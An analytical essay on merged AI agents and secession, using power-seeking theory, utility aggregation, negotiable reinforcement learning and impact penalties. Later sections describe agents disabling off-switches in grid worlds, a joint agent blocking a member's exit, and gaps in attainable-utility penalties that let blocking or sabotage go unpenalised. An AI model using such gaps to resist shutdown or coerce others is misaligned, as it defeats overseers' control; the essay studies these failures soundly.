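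A cell that holds only one agent is like a rival resource, but the rule against sharing cells had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents both have less POWER when they are adjacent, because they block each other's way. This gives them a common interest in keeping apart, which makes their POWER less opposed. A far-sighted fast learner can trap the other agent in a dead end, and it has the most POWER in exactly the states where it can do this. Harris and Suo saw signs of this option only when γ was above roughly 0.9, where they appeared fairly abruptly. If C resembles the fast learner, a far-sighted C is a greater threat to the joint agent than a short-sighted one.

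These results are weaker evidence about secession than they may seem. Harris and Suo mention in a footnote that each reward depends on where both agents are. When one agent moves, every cell's value to the other agent changes. That is why the agents can conflict even when they can pass through each other. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own position and the agents could share cells, neither agent's POWER would depend on where the other stood, and the correlation would be exactly zero. The agents in the maze have unrelated goals, but each agent's rewards still depend on what the other does. A neutral C is different, because the joint agent's objective doesn't depend on what C does.

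The slow learner also never adapts to the fast one, whereas a joint agent would normally make new plans after a secession. A correlation doesn't measure the size of a loss, and the drop from 0.680 to 0.653 is only about 4 percent. Harris and Suo describe their evidence as anecdotal and well short of a systematic study. They also found that agents with identical goals have perfectly aligned POWER. So if C leaves but continues to pursue the joint objective, a strong position for C should usually be good for the joint agent too.

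### Whether one agent's power comes at another's expense

Tarsney argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that one agent's gain in power doesn't always come at another's expense. C might therefore gain power without taking it from the joint agent, although constant-sum games and shared mazes might suggest otherwise. In his example, friends ordering a pizza together all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they're so deferential that if any one of them suggested other toppings, the others would agree. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's power.

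This changes when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. One agent can then be sure of getting the outcome it wants only if the others can't prevent it, so power is at least partly rivalrous. Tarsney leaves for future research exactly when seeking power involves disempowering others.

The friends' power resembles that of the two beginners at chess, because in both cases we hold everyone else's behaviour fixed. If two of the friends insisted on different toppings, they couldn't both get their way. A joint agent with a deferential former member is in a similar position. If C would lend its 25 units of compute whenever the joint agent asked, the joint agent could still produce 100. But it controlled those units directly when C was a member, and now it depends on C's willingness to lend them. If it keeps a copy of C's data and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that C will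 refuse, its expected output is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 86.6, or about 98.7.

The joint agent can also keep its power over the outcomes it cares about even if C doesn't defer to it at all. Compute is strictly zero-sum at the moment of separation, because the joint agent loses every unit that C takes. But if the joint agent only wants to preserve its archive, which requires 60 units, C can use its 25 units for nearly anything without affecting that goal. Their power conflicts only if C wants to damage the archive or wants so much more compute that the joint agent could end up with fewer than 60 units.

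## Objectives built from the members' interests

In Dai's version of a merger, the joint agent maximises a weighted average of the members' own utility functions, so its objective depends on who the members are, unlike the objective of preserving an archive. C's success is part of the joint agent's objective, and the 25 units C takes with it may still produce something the joint agent values. How much the joint agent loses depends on whether its objective still includes C's interests after C leaves.

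### Harsanyi's theorem

The main argument for a weighted sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states it in modern form. For a merger whose members agree on all probabilities, it needs three assumptions:

- Each member maximises the expected value of some utility function.
- The joint agent does so too.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the joint agent is also indifferent. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

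It follows that, apart from a possible constant, the joint agent's utility function has the form

U = w_A × U_A + w_B × U_B + w_C × U_C

where the w's are the member weights. A stronger condition makes all the weights positive: the joint agent must prefer one lottery to another whenever some member does and no member objects. If it also makes no difference which member has which utility, the weights are equal.

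The theorem's proof starts from Pareto indifference, which implies that the joint agent's expected utility can depend only on the expected utilities of A, B and C. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is halfway between its expected utilities from the two lotteries, and the same must hold for the joint agent. For this to hold for all such mixtures, the joint agent's expected utility must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, but later writers have proved the result in several other ways.

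The theorem was controversial because Harsanyi used it to argue that the sum of people's utilities measures how good a society is. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) names the economist Amartya Sen as a particularly strong opponent, and argues that at least one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks. Members of a merger can ignore most of this dispute because they only need a rule for running their pool, and the weights can record what they bargained for. The assumption that the joint agent maximises expected utility matters more to them, since Dai's paperclip and staple AIs would refuse to merge into such an agent.

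### If the leaver still counts

Suppose the joint agent keeps A's weight in its objective after A has left. Its loss is then

loss = the best weighted sum with A as a member − the weighted sum after the split

The loss from secession can't be negative if the joint agent could have given every member what it gets after the split. The size of the loss depends on the weights on the members' interests and the gain from pooling.

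Suppose each member's utility is ln x, the natural logarithm of the number of units spent on its interests. Every doubling of x then adds about 0.69 to that member's utility. When A leaves, it takes its 50 units and spends them on its own interests, while B and C share the other 50 equally.

| Weights of A, B and C | Pooling gain | Objective before | Objective after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
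| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | none | 3.565 | 3.565 | 0 |
| 1/3 each | none | 3.507 | 3.450 | 0.057 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 20 percent, which B and C retain | 3.748 | 3.657 | 0.091 |

With logarithmic utilities, the joint agent divides the pool in proportion to the weights. In the first case the weights match the contributions, so it was already spending 50 units on A's interests and 25 on each of the others'. When A leaves, A takes control of the 50 units but achieves the same things with them, so the joint agent's objective is unchanged even though its pool has halved. If a fire had destroyed the same 50 units while A stayed, the objective would have fallen by 0.693.

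With equal weights, each member's interests receive 33.3 units during the merger. After the split, A has 50 units and B and C have 25 each, so A's utility rises by 0.405 and B's and C's each fall by 0.288. Under the joint agent's objective, this redistribution is about as bad as losing 5.5 of its 100 units with everyone still a member.

In the third case, the pool of 100 units achieves as much as 120 would without the pooling gain. A's interests receive the equivalent of 60 units, and B's and C's receive 30 each. After the split, B and C keep working together and still get 30 each, but A has only 50. A therefore bears the whole loss, and the joint agent counts that loss because it still cares about A.

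It is unclear why A would have joined in the second case, since it gets 33.3 units inside the merger and 50 outside. With equal weights, A breaks even only if the pooling gain is at least 50 percent. At exactly 50 percent, A's interests receive 50 units whether it stays or leaves, but its exit reduces B and C from 50 units to 37.5 each if they retain the gain on their own units. The joint agent then loses 0.192. A member usually accepts a weight well below its contribution because the pooling gain is large, so the joint agent loses a lot when that member leaves.

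Real objectives may fit Harsanyi's formula only roughly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the Pareto condition still lead to something close to a weighted sum. A large loss under the weighted sum should therefore still be a loss under the true objective, but a small one may not be. If C leaves instead of A in the case with equal weights, the loss is only 0.017. A joint agent whose true objective differs from the weighted sum by up to 0.01 in each outcome could regard C's exit as a slight gain.

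### If the leaver's term drops out

The joint agent may instead stop counting A's interests once A leaves. If it does, comparing the full sum before the exit with the shorter sum after it can give a result that depends on an arbitrary choice.

A member's choices don't determine the zero point of its utility function. If we add 10 to the utility A assigns to every outcome, A will still make the same choices. While A is a member, the joint agent will also make the same choices, because its objective goes up by the same constant whatever it does. The members therefore have no reason to bargain over zero points. But when A's term drops out of the joint agent's objective, the constant does too.

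In the first case in the table, A's exit changed nothing. If we delete A's term after the exit, the sum falls from 3.565 to 1.609, which looks like a large loss. But if we measure everyone's resources as fractions of the original pool instead of in units, deleting A's term raises the sum from −1.040 to −0.693, so the same exit looks like an improvement.

If we rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, the objective falls by 0.347 in both versions. This fix works only if we shift everyone's zero point together. If we subtract 1 from A's utility alone, the objective is 3.065 before the exit and still 3.219 afterwards, so the loss becomes a gain again.

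The members can avoid this problem by agreeing to set the zero point of each member's utility at exactly what that member could get on its own. A member that leaves and gets exactly this contributes 0 to the sum, so the sum is the same whether the joint agent keeps or deletes that member's term. In the case with a 20 percent pooling gain, the objective falls from 0.182 to 0.091 either way, the same loss of 0.091 as in the table. Members who want exits to be judged consistently could write this zero point into the agreement.

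### Losing a member and losing its resources

The zero point is less of a problem if the objective uses a quantity already on a common scale, such as average resources per member. A, B and C start with an average of 100/3, or about 33.3 units. If C leaves with 25 units, the average rises to 75/2 = 37.5. If A leaves with 50, it falls to 25. The pool shrinks in both cases, but the average rises whenever the departing member takes less than the average.

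Philosophers know this pattern from average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves that with a large enough background population, average utilitarianism agrees with a theory that adds up how far each individual's welfare is above or below a critical level, which is the background population's average welfare. So in a merger with thousands of members, including someone below the average would lower an objective based on that average, while including someone above it would raise the objective.

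When a member leaves, the merged agent loses both the member and its resources. The table below separates these two losses. The last column uses the logarithmic objective with equal weights and keeps C's term throughout.

| What happens | Average per member, for C and 25 units | Average per member, for A and 50 units | Logarithmic objective, for C and 25 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member and resources both stay | 33.3 | 33.3 | 3.507 |
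| Member leaves, resources stay | 50 | 50 | no lower limit |
| Member stays, resources disappear | 25 | 16.7 | 3.219 |
| Member leaves with its resources | 37.5 | 25 | 3.489 |

When C leaves, losing 25 units lowers the average by 8.3, but dividing the remainder among one fewer member raises it by 12.5, which is a net gain. When A leaves, the average falls by 16.7 and then rises by 8.3, which is a net loss.

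The two objectives differ most when a member leaves with nothing. If C does so, the average is at its highest, because two members now share 100 units, but the logarithmic objective is at its lowest, because C's utility falls without limit as its resources approach zero. An agent that maximises the average over its current members therefore has a reason to expel C and keep C's share, unless something else in its objective rules that out. An agent that still counts former members has a strong reason not to expel C. Before joining, a member should therefore ask what will happen to its term in the objective after it leaves, as well as how large its weight will be.

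### The objective before the exit and the objective after it

A departing member's term can drop out of the joint objective in two ways. The members may have written the objective to refer to "the current members". The joint agent then has the same utility function before and after the exit, and membership is one of the facts about the world that the function depends on. Alternatively, the objective may have named A, B and C, and the remaining members rewrite it when C leaves. The joint agent then has a new goal, and the exit can be judged by either the old goal or the new one.

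Whether the merged agent loses power when C secedes can depend on whose interests the objective counts. With logarithmic utilities and equal weights in both objectives, C's exit lowers the original objective from 3.507 to 3.489. It raises an objective that counts only A and B from 3.507 to 3.624, because their interests now receive 37.5 units each instead of 33.3. Each comparison uses the same function before and after the exit, so neither depends on where the utilities' zero points are set.

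The literature on self-modifying agents suggests that they would keep their original objective. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent will not choose to change its utility function if it modifies itself only when its present function counts the result as a strict improvement. This matches the drive to preserve one's goals that Omohundro describes.

Judging by the later objective would also make success too easy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) includes a model of an agent whose actions determine its utility function at the next step. Such an agent faces some pitfalls that agents with a fixed utility function don't. If the joint agent counted any future that satisfied its future self as good, it could make every secession a success by adopting an objective that any outcome would satisfy.

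The original objective is therefore the right one for judging whether the joint agent stands to lose anything from a secession. The new objective still helps predict what happens next. If C asks to rejoin on the old terms, an agent that now serves only A and B will refuse, because their interests would fall back from 37.5 units to 33.3.

Rewriting the objective can cause a further loss. Suppose A has left with 50 units in the case with equal weights, and the joint agent can do work for A that is worth 4 units to A for each unit it uses. If the joint agent still counts A's interests equally, it will use about 8.3 units on this work, which raises the original objective from 3.450 to 3.499. If it has deleted A's term, it won't do the work, and the original objective stays at 3.450. The deletion makes no difference if the joint agent can no longer affect A.

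Keeping A's term doesn't always benefit A, though. With equal weights, the joint agent would prefer A to have 33.3 units, so it would rather B and C have the 16.7 units above that. It doesn't have this preference if the weights match the contributions.

*Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) gives a reason for the remaining members to also keep their weights relative to each other. It studies rules that form a preference for every coalition and satisfy the extended Pareto property, which means that if two separate coalitions both prefer one lottery to another, so does the coalition they form together. With at least four individuals, this requires weights that depend on who the individuals are and what they prefer, but not on which coalition they are in.

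If the remaining members change their relative weights when a member secedes, they and the departed member can agree on a plan that makes things worse by the original weights. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and A and B switch to equal weights when C leaves. A plan would lower A's utility by 1, raise B's by 1.2 and raise C's by 0.1. The merger of all three rejects it because the weighted sum falls by 0.175. After C leaves, the merger of A and B approves the plan, and so does C. If A had kept twice B's weight, the merger of A and B would have rejected it.

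### Weights that depend on predictions

Everything so far assumes that the members agree about probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) uses an example about a cake to show that fixed weights can be bad for all the members when they disagree.

Alice and Bob own a robot that will give the cake to one of them or split it. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, both get 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

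No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, the robot gives Bob the whole cake, whatever its colour. If her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits the cake, and if it is above 2/3, the robot gives Alice all of it. At each boundary, the robot is indifferent between two of these options, but it can't give both Alice and Bob 27.

Critch's theorem describes all Pareto optimal policies, meaning those that nobody can improve for one party without making them worse for another. At each step, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. It calculates each party's expected utility from that party's own beliefs, and the party's current weight is proportional to

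starting weight × the probability the party gave to what the agent has observed so far

Parties whose predictions turn out well therefore gain influence. Critch and Russell (2017) point out in *Servant of Many Masters* that if the parties have the same beliefs, these probabilities are always equal. The relative weights then never change, and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

This can make an exit reduce the objective much more than it would have at the start. Let A, B and C begin with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The joint agent makes three observations, each of which A and B had given a probability of 0.8 and C only 0.4. The weights are now 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. With logarithmic utilities and no pooling gain, the joint agent will use 4 of its 100 units for C's interests. If C leaves with its 25 units, A and B keep 75 and the objective falls by 0.164, equivalent to losing about 15 percent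 of the pool. Before the observations, the same exit would not have changed the objective.

The members agreed at the start on a policy that shifts the weights in this way, so the new weights are not a change of goal, as deleting a leaver's term would be. Critch compares the policy to an agent that is unsure which party's outlook (its beliefs and utility function) is correct and learns the answer from experience. The original agreement prescribes the current weights at this point, so they are the right ones for judging C's exit.

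A member that has lost influence also has the most reason to leave. C, for example, gets 4 units if it stays and 25 if it leaves. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) recognised this danger in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and studied how losing parties would see their prospects as the agent acts.

Their simulated agent moves across a grid representing a frozen lake. One party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes each move has a 20 percent chance of slipping. In the first test, moves never slipped. The agent set out for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. By then, the second party's weight relative to the first party's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, of its starting value.

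Desai and colleagues estimated what the losing party would expect at each point by running 100 simulations from there using that party's beliefs. The second party's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. In the other test, moves could slip, and the first one did. The first party had considered slips impossible, so its weight fell to zero at once and it could see that the agent would never go to goal 1.

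In the extreme case, C has zero weight in the joint objective. Nothing C does with its 25 units after seceding then counts toward that objective, so the joint agent loses the full value of a quarter of its pool. C gets nothing by staying.

An exit right can therefore prevent the parties from making such bets. If the loser can leave with half the cake after seeing its colour, each party gets 20 and loses the extra 7 it expected from the bet. Critch and Russell note that contracts that settle bets can attract both sides only if both will still honour them afterwards. The members could allow exits only on terms that reflect the updated weights, but C would then leave with much less than it put in.

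Critch also lists problems the theorem leaves open. A policy that serves one party and ignores the other is Pareto optimal too, so the parties still have to make sure each gets at least its best alternative to an agreement. With an exit right, that alternative remains available after the merger, and the joint agent has to match it at every step to keep every member. Parties may also exaggerate how good their alternatives are to get a higher weight.

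### Coalitions without a single utility function

Ngo, who doubts that agents would fully merge, also objects to the weighted sum. Suppose each member's utility is the number of units spent on its interests. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the joint agent spends all 100 units on A. With equal weights, every division of the units scores the same, so any slight consideration can move all 100 to one member. B and C would reject the unequal weights, and no member could rely on the equal ones. The members could draw lots for control, but the losers would have a strong incentive to break the agreement, and with an exit right they could leave.

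One reply is that a joint agent that is indifferent between its members will spend its resources on whichever member gains the most from them. If each member is equally likely to be that one, each can expect more than an equal split would give. Ngo accepts this for ideal bargaining but thinks it fails quickly once the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal, since members can't foresee every situation and can lie about their utilities. A weighted sum of utilities also can't include any value for fairness between members for its own sake.

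Ngo proposes that the members agree on a decision procedure instead, ideally one that each of them does best by following honestly. For example, two people can divide a cake by having one cut and the other choose. A larger coalition might use prediction markets to form its beliefs, auctions to choose between plans, and votes to settle what it values. Ngo calls this coalitional agency. The idea is still at an early stage, and the essay *Coalitional agency* describes its assumptions as far from obvious. One is that the parts of an agent are aware of their situation, which is easier to accept for a merged agent because its parts were once separate agents.

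Such a coalition may have no utility function from which to calculate its loss, but we can still calculate how each remaining member fares. For the vote on values, Ngo favours a random ballot, in which each voter's favourite option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Suppose that the winner directs the whole pool and that votes are proportional to contributions. A then expects 0.5 × 100 = 50 units for its interests. After C leaves with 25, A has two thirds of the votes and still expects 2/3 × 75 = 50. B still expects 25. With equal votes, A and B would each gain from C's exit, expecting 37.5 units instead of 33.3.

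The remaining members' interests will sometimes conflict. If C usually voted for plans that A liked and B disliked, C's exit hurts A and helps B. A joint agent whose objective is a weighted sum of its members' interests could add up the two effects. A coalition with only a decision procedure has no weights, so the question of whether it lost overall may have no answer beyond a list of who lost and who gained.

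*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) offers a formal theory of when members benefit from belonging to a larger agent. It represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with more probability on the outcomes the agent favours. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the merged distribution than under its own.

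Whether merging can benefit every member depends on how the members combine their distributions. Under linear pooling, the merged distribution is a weighted average of the members' distributions. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off. Under logarithmic pooling, the merged probability of an outcome is proportional to the product of the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight. Logarithmic pooling can benefit every member, but only if there are at least three outcomes, and for some sets of members no weights achieve this.

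Merging can benefit both members. For example, A gives the archive a probability of 0.699, the library 0.3 and the warehouse 0.001. B gives the archive the same probability but swaps the other two. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling raises the archive's probability to about 0.95, because each member nearly rules out the other's second choice. Both members gain about 0.086 in expected utility, which they lose if they separate.

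The theory is in some tension with Ngo's informal proposal. Logarithmic pooling, which can benefit every member, amounts to adding up the members' utilities with fixed weights, so it brings back the weighted sum. Linear pooling can't benefit everyone. As Lee and colleagues point out, it is equivalent to picking a member at random and letting it decide, which closely resembles a random ballot. A coalition that votes this way would have to rely on its pooled resources to make membership worthwhile for everyone. The theory can't be used to calculate how much those resources add, because its distributions describe what agents favour, not how many units they control.

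## Objectives built on output, holdings or a finished task

Members who can't agree on how to add up their interests could give the joint agent an objective that leaves those interests out. The agent might value the units it controls, the work it does, or some result in the world. These objectives can favour the same actions while everyone is a member, but a secession counts as a loss under some of them and not others.

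### Assets, work and results

Suppose the joint agent proves 100 theorems a year. A's units of compute prove 50 of them, and B's and C's prove 25 each. There is no pooling gain, and C leaves with its 25 units. We can compare three simple rewards invented for this example.

A control reward gives the joint agent one point a year for each unit it holds. C's departure always lowers this reward, here from 100 to 75, because a member that secedes takes its units with it. The drop is the same whatever C does with the units, and whether or not the joint agent had any use for them. The reward recovers only if the joint agent replaces them.

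An own-output reward gives the joint agent a point for each theorem it proves itself. When C leaves, this reward also falls from 100 to 75, but only because C's units were doing useful work. If C's units had been idle, the own-output reward would have stayed the same while the control reward fell by 25. If the three worked better together, and A and B can prove only 70 theorems without C, the own-output reward falls by 30.

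A world-result reward gives a point for each theorem that anyone proves. Whether it falls depends on what C does next:

| What C does each year after leaving | Control reward | Own-output reward | World-result reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proves 25 theorems | 75 | 75 | 100 |
| Proves 35, because it works faster alone | 75 | 75 | 110 |
| Proves 25, but the joint agent also proves 10 of them | 75 | 75 | 90 |
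| Stops proving theorems | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Only a joint agent with the world-result reward can gain from C's departure here. It also had less reason to merge with C. If C was already proving 25 theorems a year and pooling adds nothing, merging raises the other two rewards by 25 and leaves the world-result reward unchanged.

In practice, the difference can depend on how the joint agent counts results. Suppose the members want mathematical progress, but the agent counts the theorems in its own log of finished proofs. While C is a member, the log matches what has been proved in the world. Once C leaves, the log no longer records C's theorems, so what the members meant as a world-result reward works as an own-output reward.

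### How patience changes the loss

Suppose C's exit reduces the joint agent's reward by L a year, starting next year and continuing forever. By the formula for a constant reward at every step, the total loss, discounted to today, is Lγ/(1 − γ). That is L if γ is 0.5, 9L if γ is 0.9, and 99L if γ is 0.99. For a joint agent with the own-output reward, L is 25 theorems, so the total is 25, 225 or 2,475 theorems.

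The agent loses a quarter of its future output in all three cases, because patience raises the value of what it loses and what it keeps by the same factor. Patience matters more when the agent compares the loss with something that happens only once. If C pays an exit fee today worth 100 theorems, an agent with γ = 0.5 has a net gain of 75 theorems, while an agent with γ = 0.9 has a net loss of 125. The fee exactly offsets the loss when γ is 0.8.

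The loss also depends on how quickly the agent can replace C's units. If replacement takes five years, the loss drops from 99L to about 4.9L for an agent with γ = 0.99, but only from L to 0.97L for one with γ = 0.5. An impatient agent hardly benefits from a replacement because it had already discounted the later years to almost nothing.

If the joint agent would have reinvested what C's units produced, the loss grows each year. At 5 percent growth a year, an agent with γ = 0.9 loses a discounted total of 16.4L instead of 9L. With γ = 0.99, the total has no upper limit, because the loss grows faster than the agent discounts it. But growth at a constant percentage can't continue forever. Bostrom notes that the speed of light would limit even a spacefaring agent to polynomial growth, which is no faster than a fixed power of time. The discounted total is then finite for any γ below 1.

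Discounting also doesn't necessarily make a distant secession unimportant. Bostrom makes a similar point about an agent that keeps expanding into space. The further off its gains are, the less it values them today, but it also gives less weight to what it must give up to obtain them. If C might leave in ten years, an agent with γ = 0.9 values the loss today at 35 percent of its full size. But it applies the same 35 percent to anything it would have to give up in ten years to keep C, so the comparison it will face then is the same as if C were leaving today.

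### Tasks that need a certain number of units

Some objectives only require the joint agent to complete a task. If the task takes 70 units, the agent can still complete it after losing either B or C, because 75 units remain. It can't after losing A, because only 50 remain. Losing both B and C would also leave only 50, so once C leaves, B becomes necessary.

This clear division depends on knowing that the task takes exactly 70 units. Suppose instead that the requirement could be anything in some range around 70, with every value equally likely. The chance of success is then the chance that the remaining units are enough:

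| Units the task needs | All members stay | C leaves | A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 70 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Between 60 and 80 | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Between 40 and 100 | 100% | 58% | 17% |

The average requirement is 70 in every row. As the uncertainty grows, C's exit does more harm and A's exit is less certain to cause failure.

That is why an agent that maximises its probability of success values spare resources. Bostrom's paperclip agent, for example, would use them for repeated checks. Bostrom also describes a superintelligence that cares only about one small volume of space. It could still use resources from elsewhere to compute better plans for that space and build stronger defences around it. The benefit of extra resources may shrink quickly, but it stays above zero as long as they could reduce some remaining doubt.

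The members can write an objective that gives no value to raising the chance of success above a set threshold. Suppose the chance of success is 99.9 percent with C and 97 percent without it. When C leaves, an agent that maximises this chance loses 2.9 percentage points, while an agent whose objective requires only a chance of at least 95 percent loses nothing.

A deadline also limits how long the margin matters. If the objective is to have the archive complete on 31 December, C can leave on 1 January without affecting whether the joint agent succeeded. If the objective is to keep the archive readable for a century, C's departure could affect the outcome at any time until the century ends.

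Even when C isn't needed, its departure can delay the result. Suppose the archive takes 700 unit-years of work, and the joint agent gets a reward of 1 when it is finished. With 100 units this takes 7 years, and with 75 it takes 9 years and 4 months. The reward is worth the following amounts today:

| γ | With C | Without C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 0.478 | 0.374 | 0.104 |
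| 0.99 | 0.932 | 0.910 | 0.022 |

The moderately patient agent loses the most in absolute terms, because a very patient agent doesn't mind waiting and a very impatient one already had little interest in the archive. As a share of what it had, the impatient agent loses the most, about 80 percent, compared with 22 percent for the moderately patient agent and 2 percent for the very patient one. More patience can therefore make a delay almost harmless, even though it makes a permanent loss of output worse.

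### A penalty for changing what the agent could achieve

The faulty theorem log is an example of a misspecified reward. Designers can correct such a mistake once they notice it, but by then the agent may have done something irreversible. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed a penalty that makes such damage less likely. The agent pursues its task, but it pays for changing how well it could achieve a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. Its reward for taking action a in state s is

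R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where

Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task, and ∅ is doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest discounted total the agent could collect if it took action a now and then pursued auxiliary goal i. Dividing by Scale removes the effect of the units used to measure the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

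The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble the goal the designers should have specified. Turner and colleagues drew them at random in small grid worlds, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour, such as not pushing a crate into a corner from which the agent couldn't retrieve it.

Now suppose C has announced that it is leaving and will go unless the joint agent stops it. Assume each auxiliary goal is worth 100 to the joint agent with C and 75 without. Letting C go is the same as doing nothing, so it carries no penalty. Blocking the exit raises each goal's value from 75 to 100, so it carries a penalty of 25 per goal. The joint agent's task reward still falls if C leaves, but the penalty for blocking gives it a reason to accept that loss.

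The result reverses if the baseline, the state used for comparison, is the starting state, when C was a member. C's departure is then a change of 25 per goal, and blocking it keeps everything as it was. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that a starting-state baseline can give an agent a reason to interfere with others. In one of their test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline takes it off the belt, although the agent could reach its own goal just as quickly without doing so.

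A third baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. If C would have left in that case, the joint agent is penalized for every step during which it holds C back. But this baseline can also make the agent undo its own work. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward. Likewise, a joint agent that gets a one-off reward for persuading C to stay might collect the reward and then push C out.

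| Baseline | Penalty if C leaves | Penalty if the joint agent blocks the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, with C a member | 25 per goal | none |
| The agent never acted, and C left | none | 25 per goal at every step |
| The agent does nothing at this step, and C leaves | none | 25 per goal for each act of blocking |

The formula above uses the last of these baselines. It favours C's freedom to leave only if C can go without the joint agent's help. If C exists only as a saved copy, as it may in Dai's version of a merger, doing nothing keeps C in the merger and releasing C triggers the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers can define inaction as following some baseline policy. The members could therefore choose the policy "carry out valid exit requests and otherwise do nothing", so that refusing such a request departs from the baseline.

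The penalty must also apply to increases. Blocking C's exit leaves the joint agent more capable than letting C go, so a penalty for decreases alone would be zero. Turner and colleagues penalise changes in both directions for a similar reason: an agent that avoids shutdown can achieve more than one that is off. They tested the variants in five grid worlds, and the full method passed in all five. With a penalty only for decreases, the agent disabled its off-switch. With a starting-state baseline, it disabled the switch and also stopped a moving pallet that it should have left alone.

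A notice period creates a further problem, because a joint agent could block C early in the period at almost no penalty. Turner and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Suppose its only auxiliary goal gives 1 for every step it stays on, and γ is 0.99. Disabling the switch now is worth 100. Doing nothing now is worth 99, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore only 1, although actual shutdown would reduce the value by 100. To fix this, the calculation has to assume that the agent keeps doing nothing until the notice period ends. With that change, Turner's agent left the switch alone.

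Even with these choices, the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the reward the joint agent keeps by blocking C. Suppose the task reward is 1 for a year with 100 theorems and 0.75 for a year with 75. Blocking C then incurs a penalty of λ × 25/75 = λ/3 and prevents a loss of 0.25 in reward a year. If the agent can block C permanently with one action, the penalty outweighs the gain only if λ is greater than 0.75γ/(1 − γ), which is 6.75 when γ is 0.9 and about 74 when γ is 0.99. If C can ask again every year and must be blocked each time, a λ of 0.75 is enough at any γ.

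A large λ also interferes with ordinary work. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, agents with λ above 1 never reached their goals. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced the value of every auxiliary goal to zero. The penalty divided by Scale was then 1, so an agent with a task reward of 1 received 1 − λ in total. Proving a theorem doesn't end everything the joint agent can do, so the joint agent could tolerate a higher λ, though not an unlimited one. Buying 25 replacement units after C has left would also raise each auxiliary value from 75 to 100 and carry the same penalty as blocking C.

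These problems arise because the penalty depends only on what the joint agent can achieve, and C's freedom affects the penalty only indirectly. The joint agent would incur no penalty for sabotaging C after C's exit if the sabotage left the joint agent's own prospects unchanged.

### Valuing options for their own sake

So far, options have mattered only because the joint agent might use them. An objective can also reward options directly, for example by rewarding empowerment, which is roughly how much control an agent's actions give it over what it will later observe. Formally, empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and its later observations. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct results the agent can bring about.

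If the joint agent can reach four end states with member C and three without, its empowerment falls from 2 bits to about 1.58 bits when C leaves. The agent counts this as a loss even if it would never have chosen the fourth end state.

The result can depend on the number of steps over which empowerment is measured. If the fourth end state is a power station that takes ten steps to build, the agent can't reach it within nine steps with or without C, so it loses no empowerment over that horizon when C leaves. Over ten steps, it loses 0.42 bits. Turner criticises empowerment for sudden changes like this when the choice of horizon is arbitrary. He also mentions a proposal to minimise an agent's empowerment to limit its side effects. An agent with that objective would score 0.42 bits better after C left.

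Most objectives that reward options would probably reward something else too. Suppose the joint agent gets 1 for a finished archive and k for each bit of empowerment. C's exit raises the archive's chance from 90 to 95 percent but rules out the power station, which lowers empowerment by 0.42 bits. The exit is a loss under this objective only if 0.42k is more than 0.05, which requires k to be above about 0.12.

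### The price of blocking an exit

The members can also add a term to the objective that subtracts K if the joint agent blocks an exit. The joint agent still loses 25 theorems a year when C leaves, but with this term, blocking the exit is worse for it than letting C go.

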